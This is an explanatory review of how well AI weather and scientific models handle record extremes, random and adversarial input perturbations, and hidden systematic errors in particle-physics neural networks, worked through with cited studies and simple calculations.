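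The networks' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, as if their output had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records whatever the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records much less than the networks did. The networks also forecast too few records, and they tended to err on the same events, so comparing them with one another would have given little warning.

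Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected probabilistic networks to have similar difficulties because they train on the same data. Co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026). But Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the study, said the three networks belonged to an older generation (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

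### Forecasting an average

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, replied that the comparison was unfair. Developers train deterministic networks to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. HRES, a single physical simulation, shows one possible outcome.

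Suppose there is a 20% chance that tomorrow will reach 42 degrees and an 80% chance that it will reach 36. The average is

0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 36 = 37.2 degrees.

Suppose the existing record is 40 degrees, and the temperature has an 80% chance of peaking at 36 degrees and a 20% chance of peaking at 42. A network that forecasts the average, 37.2, never predicts a new record, even though it has weighted the odds perfectly. A simulation that picks one of the two outcomes at random, according to their odds, predicts a record one time in five. The network still has a lower mean squared error, 5.76 compared with 11.52 for the simulation.

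This explains why deterministic networks forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors when records were broken. On the days that reach 42 degrees, the network is always wrong by 4.8 degrees. The random simulation is wrong by 6 degrees four times out of five, which gives a larger root-mean-square error of 5.4 degrees. HRES did better than the random simulation would because it starts from the observed weather, so it tends to forecast higher temperatures on the days that turn out hot.

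A second invented example shows how this can favour HRES. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve around normal with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a physics run has the same variability and a correlation of 0.9 with the truth. The forecast based on that run with the lowest expected squared error predicts 0.9 times the run's departure from normal.

| | Error over all days | Error on days 15 degrees above normal | Average shortfall on those days |
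|---|---|---|---|
| Physics run | 2.24 | 2.65 | 1.50 |
| Squared-error forecast from the same run | 2.18 | 3.46 | 2.85 |

The squared-error forecast is slightly better overall but clearly worse on the extreme days, although it uses the same information. Its shortfall grows in proportion to how extreme the day is, even though the forecast has no cap and does not fail to extrapolate.

The physics-based system shows the same effect. The Centre also runs an ensemble of 50 simulations, called members, with slightly different starting states. Wessel and colleagues found that for record-breaking events, HRES was above the ensemble average more than 80% of the time and had a much lower error. The ensemble average does worse on records even though it comes from physics-based simulations, so a poor score on records doesn't by itself show that a model can't extrapolate.

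### Scoring the days without records too

Judging forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. To address this, Zhang and colleagues ran additional tests, including one on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

In June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, proposed a score that covers every day but counts only the part of the forecast beyond a threshold. For a threshold u, it is

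∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, y is the actual temperature, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. In the two-outcome example, with u at 40 degrees, three possible forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast | Score on record days | Score on other days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
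| 42 degrees for certain | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 37.2 degrees for certain | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 20% chance of 42, 80% chance of 36 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

On record days alone, the forecaster who always announces 42 degrees gets a perfect score. Over all days, the true odds score best.

A deterministic forecast gives no probabilities, so Biegert and colleagues first convert it into them. For each place and lead time, they fit the best-scoring probabilities to all the pairs of forecast and outcome, requiring only that a higher forecast shift the probabilities towards higher outcomes. The fit measures how much information the forecast contains. For example, a forecaster who has learned that one in five forecasts of 37 degrees is followed by 42 degrees can warn of a record that the forecast itself doesn't reach.

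By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES in 2020 for record temperature, wind, pressure and rain at every lead time tested. The score measures potential rather than actual performance, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the probabilities to the same data they scored. They also describe a parallel study of 2022 records in which all the models started from the same data. HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The differences came mainly from forecasts that were systematically too high or too low, which a forecaster can correct.

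### Testing the newer networks

Probabilistic networks avoid the problem because they produce an ensemble of possible outcomes instead of an average. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherGen (a version of Google DeepMind's GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They compared both with the Centre's physics ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction. They measured how often a record was hotter than every ensemble member, and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none).

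| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | – |
| Physics, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

On 19 July 2022, London set a temperature record higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble issued 36 hours earlier, but WeatherGen gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

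Physics ensembles tend to have too little spread for temperatures near the ground. The correction fixed most of the missed records, so those misses are weak evidence about whether physics or machine learning extrapolates better. The Brier score is better evidence for the networks, because they still beat the corrected ensemble on it. Wessel and colleagues found that the spread of the network ensembles was well calibrated up to five days ahead, so if these networks also lack the butterfly effect, that caused no visible problem in these forecasts.

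The study covers only heat, and only one year. Wessel and colleagues say that it doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation, but that any such limits did not make the networks' forecasts of record heat worse than the physics ensemble's.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also tested forecasts for 2022 but included cold and wind. They used a score similar to the one above, for values beyond the record, to compare the physics ensemble with WeatherNext 2, two networks from academic groups, and a small version of GenCast. Two days ahead, all four networks did better than the physics ensemble on heat, by 18% to 34%, and on cold, by 34% to 41%. On wind, three were 16% to 19% better, while the small GenCast was 29% worse. These differences shrank at longer lead times.

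About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from days on which no record fell. It gave fewer false alarms, which is useful, but was hardly better when a record did fall. In the 28 cases that beat the old heat record by at least two local standard deviations, its full forecast was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. In equally extreme cold, however, WeatherNext 2 had about half the physics ensemble's error beyond the threshold. For wind, two of the networks lost their advantage on the most extreme records when forecasting ten days ahead.

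### Two versions of the truth

The two October studies disagree about how much the networks improved forecasts of actual heat records, possibly because they used different ground truth. Weather stations don't cover the whole globe, so researchers usually judge forecasts against a gridded estimate. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues used the starting state of HRES, which comes from a newer version of the Centre's model and has finer resolution.

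These estimates often disagree about when a record was broken. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES starting state, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Scoring against HRES data also favours WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, because their developers had trained them further on such data. When scored against ERA5, the two networks lost most of their lead, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

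Wessel and colleagues then checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 stations. The networks beat the physics ensemble again, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% better. But 50–52% of the station records were above every forecast in the network ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a forecast for a grid cell tens of kilometres wide can't match the hottest spot inside it.

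The choice of ground truth also affects the original result. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed standard practice and judged the networks against ERA5 but HRES against its own starting states. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid and judged every model against the same reference. On heat and cold records two days ahead, all three networks beat HRES when that reference was ERA5, and HRES won when it was HRES's starting states. Zhang and colleagues had also checked their result against a common reference, but they used HRES's starting states, which favour HRES.

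The result for wind was more robust, since HRES had smaller errors than the networks on observed wind records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. They don't treat this as proof that the networks can't extrapolate, because averaging flattens wind peaks too.

### Cyclones in the right place but too weak

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested probabilistic networks on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. They turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability map and checked how much probability the map gave to the storm's actual position. For 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics ensemble about 90% of the time, and GenCast did so 78% of the time.

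The same two networks underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. The networks' ensembles also had calibration errors. The low wind speeds may have little to do with extrapolation, because ERA5 also underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Both networks trained on ERA5 and then on the HRES data, and their storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5.

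*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison project supported by the World Meteorological Organization, also lists weak cyclones among the systematic errors of current networks. It explains that squared error encourages smooth forecasts because it penalises a network twice for putting a sharp storm slightly in the wrong place, once for predicting a storm where none occurred and once for missing the real one.

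### Which part of the claim survives?

The evidence no longer supports the general claim that networks forecast record heat and cold worse than physics-based models do. Deterministic networks do predict too few records, so a forecaster who uses their output uncorrected will miss some. Probabilistic networks mostly forecast records better than the physics-based ensemble, although for heat much of the improvement may come from fewer false alarms.

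The claim is partly true for wind. HRES still has smaller errors on observed wind records than the deterministic networks, and probabilistic networks give mixed results on the most extreme records. For tropical cyclones, the networks are better at predicting a storm's path and worse at predicting its strength. For rain, the Dubai forecast and GraphCast's good score in 2020 are encouraging, but neither of the October tests of record-breaking weather included rain.

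None of these comparisons settles whether a network can forecast an event stronger than any in its global training data. The record studies define records locally, so a network may have trained on similar weather elsewhere. The cyclone study did not remove strong storms from the training data. Sun and colleagues' experiment is still the most direct test, and its negative result stands, but it used one early deterministic network.

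*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) used a similar design to test StormGen, a network that generates storms, on rainfall. Its developers left the 96 most extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey, out of its training data, and StormGen still generated storms as long and intense as many of them. But they gave it each storm's initial rainfall and set it to produce an extreme storm, so the result doesn't show that it would have forecast those storms.

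Even a network that can generate extreme events may get their frequency wrong. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 100 years of weather from PlaSim, the simplified climate model, and had it simulate 50,000 summers. They checked the results against 50,000 summers from PlaSim itself. The network got the frequency of heatwaves wrong, even for those expected about once a decade, which must have occurred several times in its training data.

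Its forecasts were still useful when combined with the physics-based climate model PlaSim. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 PlaSim simulations and used the network to predict which were heading for a heatwave. They repeatedly copied those simulations and dropped others, then corrected the probabilities for this selection. This gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only up to about once in 50 years.

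## How much damage does random noise do, and how much does chosen noise?

Scientific measurements contain errors, so a network has to work on inputs that are slightly wrong. Developers usually test this by adding *random noise*, meaning changes made without regard to the model, and measuring how much the output changes. A harsher test uses an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change chosen to alter the output as much as possible. A network with many inputs can pass the first test and fail the second, even when the changes are the same size.

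### The difference in a linear model

Take a model that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose every input changes by an amount e, either up or down. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel. The average change in the output is zero, and its variance is the sum of the separate variances, e²w₁² + e²w₂² + … + e²wₙ². The typical change is the square root of this:

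random signs: e √(Σ wᵢ²).

A chosen perturbation raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. All the effects then add up:

chosen signs: e Σ |wᵢ|.

No other perturbation changes the output more, if no input may move by more than e.

To compare the two, suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The sum of the squared weights is then about ns², so random signs change the output by about es√n. The average absolute value of a weight is √(2/π) × s, or about 0.8s, so chosen signs change it by about 0.8ens. The ratio is

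0.8ens / (es√n) = 0.8√n.

For 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 × 100 grey image, the chosen perturbation does about 80 times as much damage as the random one.

Running more random trials hardly helps to find the worst case. With 10,000 inputs, a tenth of the effect of chosen noise is eight standard deviations of the effect of random noise, and random signs have less than a one in a trillion chance of reaching it. A tester could try a million noisy copies of an image without seeing anything unusual. For the same reason, truly random errors will almost never have the effect of an adversarial perturbation.

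### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network is not linear, but for small enough changes around a given input it behaves almost as if it were:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where δᵢ is the change in input i and gᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to that input. The slopes take the place of the weights. Unlike weights, they vary from one input to the next, so the most damaging change to one image is usually not the most damaging change to another. The figure of 0.8√n is only a rough guide, because the slopes of a trained network are not independent random numbers. If an output depends on only a few hundred of the inputs, only those count towards n.

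Random noise that averages to zero can also cause a systematic error in a nonlinear model, though not in a linear one. The average of (x + e)² and (x − e)² is x² + e², so noise that is equally likely to be +e or −e raises the square by e² on average. Over 10,000 inputs, the sum of the squares rises by about 10,000e². Similarly, if a network responds to roughness or texture, random noise can push all of its answers in the same direction.

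Training controls the slopes only in directions where the training data vary. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* using CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. They enlarged each picture by inserting rows and columns of pixels with fixed values. A network trained on the enlarged pictures reached 95.6% accuracy, against 90.5% for one trained on the originals. Chosen perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel value reduced the accuracy of both networks to about 0.1% or less.

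The team next reset the inserted pixels to their usual values but kept the changes to the real pixels. Under one standard perturbation method, accuracy returned to 88%, so most of the damage had come through the inserted pixels, which carried no information. Those pixels never varied in training, so training did nothing to limit how strongly the network responded to changes in them.

Bai and colleagues think this explains why more accurate networks are more fragile, but the accuracy scores can't establish that, because the perturbations had already reduced both networks' accuracy almost to zero. The ordinary network, which had only real pixels, failed, and the enlarged network may not be robust to changes in its real pixels either, since the perturbations were not designed to work after the reset.

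The result still matters for scientific data, in which many combinations of variables hardly change. In the atmosphere outside the tropics, for example, large-scale winds and pressure stay close to a fixed balance, so a network trained on past weather has few examples of what should happen when they depart from it.

### A survey of five sciences

Most research on adversarial perturbations has used photographs. In December 2024, a team released the first survey to compare their effects across several sciences. Its peer-reviewed successor, which covers the same five fields, appeared in *Cell Reports Physical Science* in July 2026. In the later article, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, report that small, structured perturbations can destabilise predictions in every field, even from models that are accurate under normal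 conditions. (This is a different team from the one that tested forecasts of record-breaking weather.)

In the 2024 survey, the researchers compared chosen changes with random changes of the same size:

- For weather, they altered the input to FourCastNet at every step of forecasts from ten starting dates in 2018.
- For chemistry, they moved the atoms of a methane molecule and had a network predict its energy and the forces on its atoms.
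- For fluid dynamics, they took a physics-informed network that predicts air pressure on a wing and shifted the coordinates of 200 points on the wing's surface by 3%.
- For nuclear physics, they changed the temperature given to a network that predicts the pressure of extremely hot nuclear matter.
- For wireless communication, they disturbed the signal measurements that a network uses to choose a radio beam.

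Random noise generally did less damage than chosen noise. In the wireless test, a chosen disturbance of about 5% cut the data rate by 27%, from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second. This brought the network down to the level of the conventional method it was meant to replace.

The networks differ enormously in their number of inputs, so the linear formula predicts very different gaps between chosen and random noise:

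| Network | Inputs changed | Chosen effect ÷ random effect, if the network were linear |
|---|---|---|
| Hot nuclear matter | 1 (temperature) | 1 |
| Wing pressure | 2 (position of each point) | 1 to 1.4 |
| Methane | 15 (coordinates of five atoms) | About 3 |
| FourCastNet | About 20.7 million | About 3,600 |

These ratios are calculated, not measured. The figure for FourCastNet is probably much too high for any single output, because the weather in one place a few hours ahead depends mainly on conditions nearby. But the table explains the researchers' point about networks with few inputs. With a single input, random noise has a 50% chance of being exactly the worst change. In such cases, ordinary measurement error can do as much harm as deliberately chosen noise, and a test with random noise will find the problem.

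In the 2024 version of the survey, the researchers described vulnerability as a general characteristic of AI systems and suggested that it results naturally from training a network to be accurate. In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues instead stressed that the failures take different forms in different fields. They concluded that each science needs its own robustness tests, and added preliminary suggestions for designing sturdier models. The later conclusion is easier to defend, since differences in the number of inputs alone would produce some of the variation.

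The 2024 survey also tested a possible remedy, a randomised network in which training adjusts only some of the weights. The researchers compared it with an ordinary network on the Poisson equation, a standard test problem in physics. Under the strongest perturbation, the ordinary network's error changed by about four times its original size, and the randomised network's by about 0.4 times. Under the weakest, the ordinary network did slightly better. This measure divides each network's change in error by its starting error, so it favours a network that was less accurate to begin with.

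### Hurricane Florence with noisy data

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, tested how much random noise FourCastNet's successor can tolerate when forecasting Florence, which struck the United States in September 2018. The network starts from 73 weather variables at every point of a global grid. The team added noise to all of them, scaled to a percentage of each variable's standard deviation, and ran 30 84-hour forecasts at each noise level.

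They also tried biased noise, which shifts a whole variable up or down. In a final experiment, they replaced the starting state with random numbers scaled to each variable's usual range.

| Starting state | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Real weather with up to 10% noise | Accurate track, but the storm is too weak |
| Real weather with 20% to 50% noise | Track increasingly wrong, though in roughly the right direction; the storm is too weak |
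| Real weather with biased noise | Nonsense within a few steps |
| Random numbers only | Smooth, plausible pressure maps by the end |

The linear model helps explain why unbiased noise did so little. The noise at each grid point was independent of the noise at its neighbours, so it largely cancels wherever the network combines many points, whereas a bias does not. If a model averages the temperature at a million grid points, independent errors of 1 degree change the average by about 0.001 degrees. A bias of 1 degree changes it by a full degree, which is the most that any perturbation of that size can do.

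Lizerbram and colleagues suggest a more specific cause. The network first rescales each variable using a fixed mean and standard deviation, so a biased input is not centred on zero after rescaling. This offset could grow as it passes through the network.

The biased test was also far more severe than the test with independent noise. The smallest bias tested was 2% of a variable's mean. Sea-level pressure averages a little over 1,000 hPa, so a 2% bias adds or removes about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth, an error that any weather service would notice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the small biases that real instruments have. Real errors also tend to be correlated between neighbouring points, because one faulty satellite affects a whole strip of the map. Independent noise is probably easier to handle than the errors a forecaster will meet.

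The forecasts from random numbers are more troubling than the nonsense forecasts, which anyone looking at the map would reject. The random starting state contained no information about the weather on any day, yet within 84 hours the network had turned it into a pressure map that looked like a real one. A forecaster who checked whether the map was smooth and realistic would have accepted it. Even the errors looked reasonable, because they narrowed during the forecast as the pressures drifted towards common values.

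Two of the variables did show the problem. Surface pressure kept much of its initial randomness, and relative humidity at high altitude was negative in places, which is impossible. A simple range check on humidity would have detected the problem, but a less drastic fault in the input might not produce such signs.

Although nobody would start a real forecast from random numbers, the experiment shows that a realistic forecast is not evidence that the network used its input properly. It also casts doubt on the good result for noisy tracks, since a network that pulls every input towards familiar weather will look robust to noise. The same tendency could make it miss details that matter. Lizerbram and colleagues make this point, and note that the network underestimated Florence's strength even without noise.

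The study covers one storm and one network. It includes no physics-based forecast started from the same noisy states, so it can't show which kind of model is less affected by the noise.

### Noise in galaxy images

Random noise can also do a great deal of damage. In an early case from astronomy, *DeepAdversaries* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to sort simulated galaxies into spirals, ellipticals and mergers, using images that imitated ten years of observations by the Rubin Observatory. The network's accuracy fell from 72% to 43% on images that imitated only one year of observations, which are about three times as noisy relative to the signal. In one sample, it mislabelled 88% of the noisy galaxies as mergers.

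The noise moved most of the answers in one direction. The linear formula would not predict this, but nonlinearity allows it. The change from ten years of observations to one is also a distribution shift.

The team reduced the damage with *domain adaptation*, which trains the network to represent clean and noisy images similarly. The noisy images need no labels, so astronomers could use the method on new observations. Accuracy rose to 82% on clean images and 66% on noisy ones.

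The researchers also searched for a single pixel whose alteration would change the network's answer. They found one in 136 of 150 images even after domain adaptation, although the search took longer. They meant this to represent accidents such as dead camera pixels and cosmic rays, but it is a pessimistic test. The search looked for the pixel and colour that did the most harm, whereas a cosmic ray can hit any of the image's 10,000 pixels, with whatever brightness it produces. The result shows that a harmful pixel usually exists, but not how often an accident would hit it.

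### Which changes are realistic?

Tests with random noise can miss rare failures. Noise chosen to make a model fail can reveal failures that would never occur in practice. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* points out that even a small adversarial perturbation can produce an unrealistic input. It recommends tests based on the conditions and priorities of each field.

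One way to measure the damage from noise is to copy the errors found in the field's data. *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust* lists 11 common kinds of corruption in protein data, including errors in atom positions, missing amino acids and noise in electron microscope images. It treats these separately from the settings that users choose when they run a network. In one example, a designed protein sequence degenerates into a single repeated amino acid.

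Another way is to search for the worst change among those that could really occur, as particle physicists do when they keep a perturbation within a detector's known uncertainties. Which outputs count as harmful also depends on the task. In image reconstruction, even a small change in the output can matter if it adds or removes a detail.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) found that an attacker can steer AI forecasts by slightly altering the observations, and that these changes are hard to detect.

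### When the right answer changes too

All of these tests treat a large change in the output as a bad sign. For a photograph of a dog, this is fair, because a few altered pixels leave it a photograph of a dog. In physics, the correct output may change as well. If N is the network, F the true system and δ the change in the input, the network's own fault is

[N(x + δ) − N(x)] − [F(x + δ) − F(x)].

The first bracket requires no ground truth, which makes robustness attractive where answers are missing. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* notes that researchers can study robustness even without target values. But we can't distinguish a fragile network from a faithful one from the first bracket alone, and the second bracket requires the true system or a good substitute for it.

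In the 2024 survey's methane test, the researchers correctly compared the network's prediction for each altered molecule with a new quantum-mechanical calculation, since moving the atoms changes the molecule's real energy. Nobody can do the same for the weather, because the atmosphere can't be rerun from a slightly different state. If testers compare a forecast made from an altered starting state with the weather that occurred, even a perfect model will show an error.

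In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes to the starting weather that would turn ordinary hurricanes into extreme ones. A *gray swan* is a plausible extreme event that has never occurred. They used NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver with a neural network, and started from the weather of 22 September 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was moving north over the Atlantic. A computer search adjusted this starting state over 1,000 rounds, with a penalty for large adjustments. The goal was a deep storm two days later where Hurricane Sandy had come ashore in 2012.

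Without the changes, the model forecast that Fiona would reach Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa. With them, it forecast that the storm would turn sharply west towards the American coast and deepen to 919 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Sandy's minimum was 940 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal also forced the changes to be smaller by making the penalty five times as heavy, but the forecast storm still reached 940 hPa.

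They then made 1,000 random changes of similar average size. None of the resulting storms came close to the extreme one in position or strength. The linear model showed the same contrast, but the comparison here was not exact because the random changes affected only temperature.

The chosen changes also made physical sense. The most important ones were in a trough, a southward dip in the jet stream, to the west of the hurricane. They shifted the trough so that it merged with the hurricane. The storm stayed near its ordinary path when the researchers kept only the changes around the hurricane, but it reached 954 hPa on a path like the extreme one when they kept only the changes elsewhere. The same method produced storms of 922 to 936 hPa from four other hurricanes.

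This shows how sensitive the model is, which may differ from how sensitive the atmosphere is. The model's grid points were about 300 km apart, too far to represent a hurricane's core, and the unaltered forecast made Fiona far weaker than it really was. Two higher-resolution versions of NeuralGCM gave similar storms from the altered state, at 927 and 929 hPa, but they also contain networks. Hakim and Agrawal say high-resolution traditional models still need to confirm the result. They also found that the altered trough was about as cold as any measured there at that time of year, so the event may be very unlikely.

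Independent evidence suggests that the atmosphere behaves this way. Weather models whose equations come from physics rather than training are also sensitive to small changes in the starting state, and meteorologists have used them since at least the 1990s to calculate which changes would alter a forecast most.

A network can therefore be wrong by responding too little to a change in its input. The weather networks that lacked a butterfly effect and the co-folding models that kept a drug in a ruined binding pocket would look stable in a test that counted every response as an error.

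### Patterns that people cannot see

Some sensitivity may be justified even when no one has a physical explanation for it. Researchers usually call a perturbation adversarial if it changes the network's answer but not a person's. That definition assumes that people perceive everything relevant, which is reasonable for photographs of dogs. In protein folding and particle physics, networks may succeed because they use complicated patterns that people can't perceive.

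An experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 gives this idea some support. They altered photographs so that a network mislabelled them, for instance by taking a dog for a cat. They then trained a second network only on altered photographs with the wrong labels. The second network could classify ordinary photographs correctly, although it had never seen a correctly labelled one, so the subtle changes that made a dog pass for a cat must have contained some real information about cats. When the team instead removed such fragile patterns from the training images, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

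Eric Wallace objected that the first network had learned from correct labels, and that the altered images had passed what it learned to the second network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only the fragile patterns could have passed it on.

According to one argument in the philosophy of science, however, some useful patterns may be *artefacts*, which arise from the way an instrument or method interacts with the world, rather than features of nature. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn has not changed. A listener who doesn't know about this Doppler effect will wrongly conclude that the horn changed, while one who does can use the effect to work out the train's speed. On this view, scientists should not automatically discard a network's fragile patterns, but they should not rely on them before they know where the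 patterns come from.

Researchers can investigate a pattern by training networks of different designs on the same data and checking whether it appears in all of them. If the pattern depends on one design, it is probably an artefact of that design. Even if all the networks share it, it could still be a common weakness, because a perturbation made for one network often fools others with different designs and training data.

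## Can an error inside the measurement uncertainty become a false discovery?

Particle physicists usually find a new particle by counting collisions of a certain kind and checking whether there are more than known physics should produce. The expected number comes from a simulator, so an error in the simulation can look like a new particle or hide one.

Suppose known processes should produce 10,000 collisions that pass some selection. Chance makes such a count vary, with a standard deviation of about √10,000 = 100. If the experiment records 10,500, the excess is five standard deviations, the usual threshold for a discovery. But if the simulation that predicted the 10,000 could be wrong by 2%, or 200 collisions, the combined uncertainty is √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224, and the excess is only 2.2 standard deviations. The 2% is a *systematic uncertainty*, an allowance for errors that don't average out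 as more data arrive. Physicists who don't know to include it may announce a particle that does not exist.

### How physicists check a simulation

Physicists train a network on simulated collisions, called *events*, which come with known labels. The network learns to separate the signal, the process they are looking for, from the background, which is everything else. They then apply the network to real events.

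Physicists test the simulation in a *control region*, a part of the data where they expect almost no signal. There they compare real and simulated events one variable at a time, for example by plotting the momentum of the most energetic particle. They usually also compare linear correlations between pairs of variables. They typically don't look at the data in the *signal region*, where a new particle would appear, until they have finalized the analysis.

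To estimate the systematic uncertainty, physicists change the simulation in ways that known physics allows, such as altering the detector's response, and record how far the result moves. Where the theory is uncertain, they often run two different simulators and use the difference between the results as the estimate. These methods have a good record, including in the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

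A simulation can match the data in every plot and still get the joint behaviour of the variables wrong. Suppose a detector records three quantities, each either high or low. In the simulation, signal events always have an even number of highs and background events an odd number. Within each class, each quantity is high half the time and no two are correlated, but a network can still learn the rule and separate the classes perfectly. If real signal events had an odd number of highs, the plot of each quantity and the correlation between each pair could still match the simulation, but the network would classify them all as background.

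Real errors are unlikely to be so extreme, but one could go unnoticed in any of many combinations of inputs. A network with 87 input variables, which is not unusual, has 3,741 pairs of inputs and 105,995 triples. Networks often beat older methods because they use such combinations.

### An early warning

In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) imagined a worst case in which a demon alters each collision before the detector records it. The demon confuses the network as much as possible while disturbing the usual checks as little as possible.

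They simulated *jets*, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce, and trained two networks to pick out jets from a particle called the Z boson. One network used four quantities that physicists had designed, such as the jet's mass. The other used the momentum and direction of up to 64 energy deposits in each jet, about 200 numbers in all. If a network keeps a fraction ε_S of the signal and ε_B of the background, it multiplies the significance of a discovery by

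ε_S / √ε_B.

The detailed network reached about 2.5 and the simple one about 1.5.

Nachman and Shimmin then trained a third network to act as the demon. It could change each momentum by at most 2% and each direction by a similarly small amount, and it had to leave the mass and momentum of background jets nearly unchanged. In the control region, the altered and unaltered jets agreed within statistical uncertainty. In the signal region, the discovery significance fell by about 25% for the detailed network and 15% for the simple one. A 25% loss would reduce a five-sigma result to 3.75 sigma. These changes made signal look like background, so they would have hidden a real particle rather than produced a false discovery.

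Small changes had almost no effect on the detailed network when the researchers stopped its training early, when it was no more accurate than the simple one. There were exceptions, but the pattern suggests that its extra accuracy came from details that small changes can destroy.

### MiniFool and the tau neutrinos

A 2% change may be tiny for one measurement and implausibly large for another. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, therefore weighed each change against the uncertainty of the measurement itself. For an event with N measured values xᵢ, their algorithm looks for altered values xᵢ′ that minimise

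(1/N) Σ ((xᵢ − xᵢ′) / σᵢ)² + (f(x′) − g)².

Here σᵢ is the uncertainty of measurement i, f is the network's score for the class it originally chose, and g is the target score, normally 0. The first term penalizes changes to the data, and the second penalizes failure to change the network's answer. The score lies between 0 and 1, so the second term never exceeds 1. The algorithm therefore leaves the answer unchanged if changing it would take a typical change of more than one standard deviation per measurement.

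The team multiplied all the uncertainties by a factor s and found how large s had to be to change the answer. This test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so they could apply it to real events from IceCube, a detector that uses a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice to record neutrinos. In 2024, the IceCube collaboration reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, which are hard to distinguish from other types, and expected an average of 0.5 false candidates.

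With the measurement uncertainty set at a realistic 10% (s = 1), one of the seven candidates changed class. The other six did not change until s was about 10, where the errors would be as large as the signals. In simulations, electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos usually changed class at s = 1 or below, as that one candidate did. If the expected number of false candidates is 0.5, the chance of at least one is 39%, so one doubtful event is not surprising. The test doesn't prove that the other six are real tau neutrinos, because it relies on comparing them with simulated mistakes.

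The researchers found the same pattern in simulated jets from the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The network's confident wrong answers were easier to change than its confident correct ones. But the researchers had no realistic uncertainties for the network's more than 600 inputs, so the size of the changes has no physical meaning in this test.

### Changes that pass the usual checks

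MiniFool treats each event separately, so it can push the same measurement upwards in every event. A physicist would see that in an ordinary plot. A largely overlapping team removed this weakness in May 2026. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, set four conditions on the changes:

- They stay within the known uncertainty of each measurement, up to three standard deviations.
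- They leave the plots of single variables essentially unchanged.
- They have no preferred direction and are spread around zero, like ordinary measurement errors.
- They preserve the correlations between variables.

To find such changes, the team maximised

classification error − λ₁χ² − λ₂ × average of (Δᵢ/σᵢ)²,

where Δᵢ is the change in measurement i, χ² measures how far the single-variable plots have moved, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The formula doesn't enforce the fourth condition. The team relied on the changes being small, and afterwards confirmed that the linear correlations had hardly moved.

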